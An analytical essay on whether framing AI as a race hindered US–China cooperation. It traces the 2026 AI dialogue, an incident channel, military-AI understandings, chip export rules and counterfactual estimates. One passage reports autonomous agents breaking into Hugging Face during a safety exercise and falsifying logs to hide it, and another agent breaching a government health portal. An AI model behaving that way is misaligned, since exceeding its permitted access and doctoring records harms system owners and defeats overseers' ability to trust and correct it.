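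The evidence that race framing caused this is mostly indirect. Baker and colleagues think that lawmakers in both countries backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other. Less interest in regulation probably meant less demand for ways to check compliance, but this doesn't show that anyone refused to fund verification research because of China.

Methods for verifying an AI agreement may also be undeveloped simply because the issue is new. Advanced AI became a major policy issue only in 2023, whereas nuclear inspectors have had decades to improve their methods. The National Security Commission on AI recommended research on verification despite its heavy use of race language.

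Competition with China may have encouraged some of the work. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on, among other sources, a 2024 design for enforcing American chip controls through software in the chips, and a RAND report on features that could exempt some chips from the controls. Shavit suggests, as do Baker and colleagues, that better verification could let the United States replace broad restrictions with checks on how China uses the chips it buys. But this research has limited value for a treaty, because a system that lets Washington monitor Chinese chips doesn't let Beijing monitor American ones, and Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust software supplied by an American company.

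Race framing more plausibly affected how dangerous inspections seemed. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, after an earlier round of talks had failed, the 1987 missile treaty became possible when the superpowers came to see inspection as a mild security risk. Beijing was less likely to come to that view while American officials wanted the largest possible lead. But even if it had admitted inspectors, they would have had no reliable way to find hidden sites or confirm what the chips had computed.

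## The AI dialogue of 2026

The United States and China started talking about AI risk in 2026 while American officials were still describing AI as a race that their country had to win. Trump did so in the same press conference in which he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. The talks are therefore the hardest case to reconcile with the critics' claim that race framing prevents the two countries from cooperating on AI risk.

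The claim looked much stronger before then. The two governments seem to have held no dedicated AI talks for the first 20 months of Trump's second term, and they kept arguing over the technology. By May 2026, as TAG24 reported, the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta from acquiring a Chinese-founded AI agent tool. An observer that April could reasonably have concluded that the critics were right, at least about regular talks.

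### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May. Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". The governments could easily share this aim, since neither has to give anything up to stop criminals from getting its companies' models.

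The first exchange took place four months later, on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, as part of a round of trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News.

In Geneva, a White House technology official and a State Department official had met a Chinese diplomat. Bessent was the lead American official on relations with China as a whole, and Bessent and He were already negotiating over trade. Officials of that rank can get a decision from their presidents quickly, and they have a reason to keep the overall relationship calm. But the arrangement ties the AI dialogue to talks on tariffs and minerals, so a breakdown in the trade talks could end the AI dialogue too.

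The incident channel began as an American proposal. Bessent said after the September exchange that the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The two presidents adopted the idea within days. The White House announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents in a fact sheet released late on 25 September, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes. China's foreign ministry announced much the same thing.

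Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government said which incidents would count. Trump had not sounded eager for more. Before the summit he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way. At the White House, Xi spoke instead of a responsibility to keep AI under human control (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

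Chinese state media soon described a more ambitious agenda than Trump's remark implied. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators had run short of time in September and planned to take up specific issues in November. It suggested three:

- a shared way of grading AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control;
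- rules on which incidents each government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't;
- a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI governance.

The account attributes only the November plan to people involved in the negotiations, so the list may not be Beijing's official position. Still, the list treats a model escaping human control as a practical problem that needs a reporting deadline, whereas the Chinese delegation in Geneva reportedly did not. Penalties for failing to report would also go further than anything the governments announced in September.

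### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American aims for the next round in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He said the American objective was "to de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)).

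Sharing testing methods would go further than an incident channel. American critics of cooperation had objected that such methods could help China develop dangerous capabilities, but Bessent was now proposing to exchange at least some of them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese government said afterwards that both countries had pledged to cooperate more on AI, but it gave no details. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also reached an understanding about military AI, but this understanding did not appear in any written statement from the meeting.

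The scope of the understanding is unclear because Bessent described it in several ways during one interview. He said, as quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break the first version of the rule, but probably not the other two.

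In every version, the understanding covers much more than the sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed in Lima. It is also much less firm, because both governments accepted the Lima wording, while the public account of Shenzhen depends on one American official's summary. According to Xinhua's report, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

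Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" on 20 November was even vaguer. He gave no date and did not say what the guardrails would restrict. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) nevertheless called the promise a new move, because he had always insisted that regulating AI would help China. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Two months earlier he had wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was, so his stated position on rules had changed.

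### Race language and the November chip rule

Trump's language about winning had not changed. While announcing the guardrails, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins." He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. Bessent, who had objected that spring to any other nation setting the global standard, still told CNBC in November that "we must stay ahead", and he called Chinese models dangerous. In September, Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones.

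CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could try to beat China while working with it to limit military AI. He answered that these were "two very different" matters and that keeping a human involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". His answer helps to explain how race framing and cooperation could coexist, since an official who believes in the race can accept any agreement that doesn't affect who wins it, such as a promise to warn the other side about accidents.

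That leaves out limits on development. Trump resisted calls to slow AI down, arguing that this would help China catch up with American companies, according to the Associated Press. The race was his stated reason for refusing, as the critics predict. The records of the Geneva talks contain no such statement. He might have refused anyway, given his dislike of regulation and his concern for the value of AI companies. But his argument is some of the most direct evidence for the critics' case, and it concerns the hardest level of cooperation to achieve.

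The United States also tightened its chip controls during the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the new rule in a release dated 15 November and filed it the next day. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule closes a large gap in the older controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but left it unclear whether they could rent them in another country. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of processing power. That power can come from one data centre or from several linked ones that share work, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).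 An Nvidia H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. A company running that many for 90 days, at the 40% of full speed assumed earlier, could do only about a fortieth of the calculations in a 10^26 training run.

Data centres that already have the chips also need permission if they start renting that much computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. At the same time, it formally rescinded the quotas that Biden had announced in his last week in office, which Trump had never enforced. The changes loosened some controls and tightened others, but for Chinese companies they mostly tightened them.

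Unusually, the Bureau announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the wording as a sign that American agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish.

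Bessent's department wrote a major restriction on Chinese access to computing power in the same month that he was preparing AI talks with China. At the earlier talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation had quickly turned the discussion to chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new restriction, but Xi broke decades of precedent to greet Trump at the airport. Xi told Trump that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The new chip control did not stop the leaders from discussing AI, at least in the week it appeared.

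### Why the talks resumed

The most obvious change since 2024 was that AI had become more dangerous in ways governments could see. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. Bessent's first stated aim, keeping powerful models from non-state actors, closely matches that concern. In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

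The July attack came too late to explain the May agreement, but it probably helps to explain why the September agreement focused on incidents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if similar agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Bessent and He could discuss an event that had already happened, whereas Sullivan and Wang's generation of negotiators had to argue about such dangers in the abstract.

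The trade truce probably made the talks possible. The Chinese government wanted to avoid another round of tariffs and export controls, and it saw Trump as friendlier than much of his administration. "Trump is Xi's best option," said Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis. Agreeing to an AI dialogue that the Americans wanted was a way to please him without giving up much. But the truce alone does not explain the timing, since the trade war had cooled in late 2025, about half a year before the presidents agreed to discuss AI. The new cyber risks gave both governments a reason to hold the talks.

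It may also have helped that Chinese officials could complain about chips elsewhere. Tsinghua's Sun Chenghao had recommended separate meetings on that subject in May, and the September texts on the AI dialogue mention only risks and benefits. Since the same two officials led the trade negotiations, He could raise export controls there without taking time from the AI talks. It is hard to judge from public statements how strictly they kept the subjects apart. The chips may have become less important to Beijing too. Mint quotes Bessent as saying there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 because China was developing competing chips.

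Trump's hold over his party is a plausible explanation, but there is less evidence for it. Republicans had condemned even Biden's narrow renewal of the science agreement. Trump could announce joint guardrails with Xi and expect fewer complaints from his own side, much as Richard Nixon's anti-communist record protected him when he visited Beijing in 1972. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Trump's confidence in the American lead also "gives him more leeway" to approve AI discussions. If so, a leader may find it easier to talk when he believes he is winning the race, and the race framing hinders cooperation mainly when the lead looks small.

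If Trump's political position was decisive, the 2026 dialogue is weaker evidence against the critics than it first appears. Race framing could still make compromise politically damaging for most American politicians, and Trump could be unusually able to withstand the damage. But the truce and the cyber incidents are better supported explanations, and both would have given another president reasons to talk too. None of these explanations requires American officials to have stopped describing AI as a race.

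### The position at the end of November

| Level of cooperation | What the two governments had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Held one exchange in September and planned another for November | Confirmation that the November round took place |
| Joint statement | Issued closely matching announcements in September | An agreed text on military AI or on guardrails |
| Incident channel | Agreed to create one | A definition of an incident, named staff and a procedure |
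| Verified limit | Nothing | Everything |

Only one report, published by United Daily News on 21 November, gives a date for the November round. It said both sides had confirmed the 27th and that preparations were under way through the trade consultations. Three days later, the caption to an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month. Both reports predate the 27th, so the round is best treated as scheduled rather than held. Korea JoongAng Daily had taken the September promise of another exchange to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, the two countries kept the promise on time, but a conversation between presidents is not the working-level contact that makes talks regular.

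The incident channel was also still a plan. Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents, but officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' AI safety institutes. He adds that whether it survives a crisis would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An American company that has lost control of a system may not want to tell its own government how this happened, let alone China's.

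Some American experts doubt that the two countries will go much further. According to VOA, McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Chan considers "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In China, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year's meetings but doubted that summits would change America's decision to compete.

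McGuire spoke before Shenzhen, and the understanding on military AI and the promised guardrails went somewhat beyond what he had seen. They don't refute him, because they don't yet oblige either government to do anything against its will. Melanie Sisson of Brookings also expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could lay the foundation for later ones. The incident channel would be no less useful if her colleague's forecast about a treaty proved right.

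The G20 summit in Miami was still to come, on 14 and 15 December. Trump said Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reported that Washington was narrowing the summit's agenda to its own economic priorities. Any progress on AI therefore seemed more likely to come from a private meeting between Trump and Xi than from the G20 as a whole.

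The dialogue may face a more serious test in January. The trade truce expires on the 10th unless the two governments extend it, and a new Congress takes office that month. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on AI chips. China has previously withdrawn from climate and nuclear talks over unrelated disputes, and the officials responsible for the AI dialogue would also handle any trade dispute.

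## What would have happened without the race framing

The ten cases from 2011 to 2026 don't all favour the same explanation.

| Case | Cooperation reached on AI | Race framing | Explanation the case favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's turn against China, 2011–2024 | None | None in 2011, strong by 2024 | Older American hostility, but only for a verified limit |
| Security-minded researchers, 2018–2023 | None, though some proposed talks | Mixed | Chip export controls, which some of them helped design |
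| Chip controls, October 2022 | None | Implied by the aim of the largest possible lead | Chip export controls, mainly for a verified limit |
| Official talks, 2023–2024 | Joint statement; one meeting | Fairly mild | Chip export controls and Chinese policy |
| China's suspended security talks, 2022–2024 | A non-binding text on military AI, with many other countries | Mostly irrelevant | Chinese policy and conduct |
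| Unofficial dialogues, 2019–2026 | Regular meetings, but only between experts | Rising | Politics in general |
| China's safety institutions, 2023–2025 | None with Washington | Strong in Washington by 2025 | Chinese policy, for a verified limit |
| American AGI strategy, 2024–2025 | Official talks lapsed | Very strong | Race framing, along with dislike of regulation |
| Verification methods, 2023–2026 | No verified limit | Strong | Verification |
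| AI dialogue, 2026 | One exchange, matching announcements and a planned incident channel | Very strong | Evidence against race framing, except for a verified limit |

No case produced a verified limit, regardless of how Americans were describing AI at the time. In most cases, Chinese officials complained about things Washington had done, such as restricting chips or arming Taiwan.

The evidence on regular talks is mixed. Official talks lapsed in 2025 as race language hardened, which fits the critics' view, but they resumed in 2026 under the same president, who was still using that language. Race framing alone can't explain both results. The critics could argue that it matters only when nothing else is pushing the two governments together. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than that the framing made agreement impossible.

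### Rules for imagining a different history

Fearon (1991) says in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who can't run an experiment can test whether one event caused another in two ways. They can look for similar real cases in which the supposed cause was missing, or they can imagine the same case without it.

Comparing real cases can separate possible causes only if there are enough cases. Researchers measure this by degrees of freedom, which are the number of cases minus the number of possible causes minus one. Ten cases and five possible causes leave four. Even that overstates what the comparison can show, because several cases share the same president and chip rules, and race language, hostility and chip restrictions all grew over the same years. To separate these causes, we have to ask what would have happened without each one.

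It is easy to imagine a history that suits one's own argument. Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in a book that first came out in 1996, therefore proposed standards for judging counterfactuals. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, restates and adds to them. Four matter most here:

- **Change as little as possible.** Levy's example is Al Gore winning the 2000 presidential election, which would have taken only a few different ballots in Florida.
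- **Keep the story consistent.** The change must be compatible with everything else the argument relies on, a condition that philosophers call cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel imagined America without railways and supposed that cars would have developed in their place. But the technology needed for cars would also have made railways possible.
- **State each step, and use few of them.** Suppose milder language would have led to an agreement only if Washington then made an offer, Congress tolerated it and Beijing accepted. If each step had a 70% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of an agreement would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.
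- **Check the reasoning against real cases.** A rule about how governments behave should also hold somewhere in actual history.

In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) applied a more formal counterfactual analysis to US–China relations. They interviewed 15 experts, sorted opinion into four schools of thought, and estimated how each school's forecasts would shift if history had gone differently in one of four ways, such as the United States never invading Iraq or Afghanistan. None of the changes turned a likely event into an unlikely one. For the school most worried about China, for example, a better-defended Taiwan lowered the estimated chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years only from 39% to 32%.

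This pilot study measured what experts believe rather than what would have happened, and it left out the trade war. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about claims that one different decision would have transformed the relationship. Starting an AI dialogue is a much smaller change, since two presidents can do it in a single meeting.

### What else Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside

The Woodside summit of November 2023 is a good real-world comparison, because the same two leaders discussed AI and several other disputes in one four-hour meeting. They promised talks on AI risk, but went further on military contacts and illegal drugs.

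Biden and Xi restored the talks on defence policy and on military conduct at sea that China had cancelled after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. According to the Washington Examiner's *Biden and Xi reach agreement on fentanyl and military-to-military communication* (2023), they also agreed on contact between defence chiefs, between senior commanders and between ships.

NAM's *Biden, Xi Agree on Military Communications, Curbing Fentanyl* reports that China agreed to act against specific companies that make the ingredients of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The two governments launched a working group on drugs on 30 January 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024). This was 11 weeks after the agreement, whereas the AI delegations took six months to meet. Still, Madhani, Long and Tang (2023) called the agreements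 on fentanyl and military communications modest.

Hostile framing doesn't explain the difference well. Americans had worried about China's armed forces for much longer than about its AI. If describing China as a threat were enough to prevent cooperation, military contacts should have been among the hardest to restore. The critics could answer that race framing is a special case, because nobody is trying to win a fentanyl race and a call between commanders doesn't change which military is stronger, but a conversation about AI accidents wouldn't change who was ahead in AI either.

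Bargaining value explains more of why AI talks fared differently from military and drug talks. China had suspended the military and drug talks in August 2022, so it could offer to resume them without making a new concession. Washington also badly wanted China to police its own chemical companies, which no other government could do. China had no earlier AI talks to resume. Chinese officials wanted relief from chip controls in return, and the Americans refused to negotiate over that.

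AI was also a newer subject, while the military channels had established procedures that officials could return to. An American official told reporters at Woodside that there had been enough progress on AI for "early stage mechanisms" but not for a formal declaration.

By September 2026, US–China cooperation on AI had caught up with cooperation on military crisis communications. CBS News reported that Trump and Xi agreed at the same summit to set up an AI incident channel and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Race language was much stronger by then than in 2023, so it probably wasn't the main reason AI had lagged behind. It mattered more that AI incidents had given both governments something specific to discuss.

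### Three alternative histories

The table gives the estimated chance that the two governments would have reached each level of cooperation by the end of 2025, a few months before Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue. By then they had made the joint statement in Lima but held only one official meeting on AI. Other outcomes were possible, so the first row gives the chance of each level without any change to history. The percentages are judgements and could easily be wrong by 10 or 15 points, except for the very small ones.

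| Change to history | Regular talks | Joint statement | Working incident channel | Verified limit | Confidence in the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 10% | Under 1% | Moderate |
| Researchers stay silent, but the chip rules come anyway | 20% | 75% | 10% | Under 1% | Fairly high |
| The rhetoric stays, but there are no chip rules | 30% | 85% | 15% | About 1% | Moderate |
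| American framing is cooperative, but Chinese conduct is unchanged | 50% | 85% | 25% | About 2% | Low |
| American framing is cooperative and there are no chip rules | 60% | 90% | 35% | Up to 5% | Low |

#### Researchers stay silent

If from 2018 onwards CSET's staff and other researchers worried about advanced AI had published nothing about competition with China, companies would still have used China to argue against regulation, as Zuckerberg did before CSET existed. The National Security Commission on AI would probably still have written that America must win, since congressional leaders chose most of its members.

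It is harder to assume that the chip rules would have been written without the race framing, because former CSET staff worked on them. But the Trump administration had already used similar rules against Huawei, and other officials would soon have seen from ChatGPT why AI chips mattered. The controls might have come a year later, and the Chinese delegation in Geneva would then have made much the same complaint. Trump's team would also have had the same reasons to lose interest in 2025, because its dislike of regulation didn't come from researchers who feared AI.

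If CSET researchers had said nothing about China, their arguments for working with it and against exaggerating its AI capabilities would also have been missing, and a joint statement might have been slightly less likely.

#### The rhetoric stays without the chip rules

Suppose Sullivan had rejected the plan for broad chip controls in 2022 and kept to restrictions on particular companies and military supercomputing centres. This is the easiest of the three changes to imagine, because the plan's supporters were a small group who had to persuade the rest of the government. Fearon also expects specific policy decisions to be easier to vary in a thought experiment than broad causes such as nationalism.

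If the chip rules had been refused at first, someone would probably have proposed them again. Levy quotes McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Kennedy, on the Vietcong attack at Pleiku that supposedly drew America further into Vietnam: "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." ChatGPT's success would have been another occasion to propose the rules, so both Biden and Trump would have had to keep refusing them.

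If they had, Beijing would have had less reason to distrust American safety proposals. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues, as Arbel and Tokson do, that race framing can provoke the race it describes. But the Chinese responses Werner describes fit this history better than her argument about language. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chips, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Both were responses to American trade restrictions, and China would have needed them much less if its companies could have bought the chips they wanted.

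The Geneva meeting would probably have gone better, although Chinese officials would still have had older complaints, such as the treatment of Huawei. The American election would still have interrupted the talks, and Trump's team would still have had little interest in AI safety, so removing the chip rules raises the chance of regular talks by only about ten percentage points.

Events in 2026 roughly support the view that the controls had a modest effect on cooperation, since the agreement on an AI dialogue followed a loosening of the controls but remained in place after a new restriction in November. A limit would have been a little easier to verify without the controls, because China would have built fewer chip factories for inspectors to check. The inspectors still couldn't have determined what the chips were computing.

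#### American framing is cooperative

In the last alternative history, American officials describe AI mainly as a shared danger from 2021 onwards, but Washington still imposes the chip rules and Beijing behaves as it really did. Washington might then have offered China the regular dialogue that the National Security Commission on AI had recommended. If Beijing had accepted, it would probably have suspended the talks in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. But at the Woodside summit in November 2023, the AI talks would have been one more suspended channel to restore. They would already have had their own officials and agenda, and the two governments might have held two or three meetings in 2024.

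Race framing probably did the most harm in 2025, when the American administration let the talks lapse. An administration that considered AI a shared danger would have had little reason to do that, and this difference accounts for most of the rise from 20% to 50%.

The race language of 2025 is hard to remove without changing much else. Trump's officials would have had to think differently about AI regulation as well as about China. If another candidate had won the 2024 election, the new president would also have had different advisers and a different trade policy. Some of the 30-point gain is therefore due to those changes rather than to dropping the race framing.

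A cooperative administration might also have struggled to get money for AI from Congress. Werner opposes the race framing but calls it essentially the only effective way to win support from both parties for government spending on AI. Without it, work on verification could have been harder to fund.

Chinese conduct would have limited the gains from friendlier language. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reports that even at the cordial Shenzhen meeting in 2026, Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could seriously set back relations. Verifying a limit on AI would still have required China to reveal its computing power while it was behind the United States, and nobody had a reliable way to find hidden data centres.

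### Whether the framing and the chip rules can vary separately

In Triolo's view, the same people and ideas produced both the race framing and the chip controls. Someone who agrees could object that these histories make little sense because they remove one while keeping the other.

Fearon argues that someone raising this kind of objection must show that the change would have brought other changes that affected the result, not just say that it could never have happened. That is hard to show for the history without chip rules, because race language and restrictions have sometimes moved in opposite directions, as they did in July 2025.

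The objection is stronger against the history with cooperative framing. Officials who saw AI mainly as a shared danger would probably have written narrower chip rules than Sullivan's colleagues did. The fairest test for the critics may therefore be to remove both the race framing and the chip rules, as in the last row of the table. Regular talks then become three times as likely as in real history. A verified limit remains very unlikely, because removing them wouldn't make it any easier to check.

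Even the last row overstates the effect of the race framing, because Washington had other reasons for some of the controls and would have imposed those anyway.

### Delay or prevention

By the end of November 2026, the two governments had held an exchange on AI and agreed to an incident channel. Defenders of the race framing could conclude that it had not prevented either step. Critics could reply that it had delayed both, and that delay can do serious harm.

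An agreement is delayed if roughly the same one comes later, and prevented if the opportunity passes for good. Regular talks were delayed. About 28 months passed between the Geneva meeting in May 2024 and the next dedicated exchange in September 2026. The race framing can't explain all of that time:

| Period | Length | Main causes of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 8 months | The American election and slow preparations |
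| January 2025 to May 2026 | 16 months | Race framing, dislike of regulation and the trade war |
| May to September 2026 | 4 months | Arranging the first exchange |

The race framing could therefore have caused at most about 16 months of the delay, and probably less, because other causes also contributed during that period.

How much the lost time mattered depends on what the governments would have done with it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. American and Chinese officials could have worked on such scenarios in 2025. But earlier talks might also have failed, because the incidents that made runaway AI harder to dismiss didn't happen until 2026.

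Even a short delay in opening an incident channel can matter, because an accident could happen before it opens. Nothing suggests that a channel to Beijing would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but an AI agent that got into Chinese infrastructure could have caused a crisis while no channel existed. That danger remained in November 2026, when the channel was still only planned.

Race framing has probably not yet prevented a verified limit on AI, because the two governments could not have checked compliance anyway. It may prevent one once verification methods improve. In September 2026, Trump explained why he didn't want to share AI with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more. Inspectors would need access to American data centres as well as Chinese ones, so a president who reasons this way could reject a limit even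 after researchers had found a reliable way to verify it.
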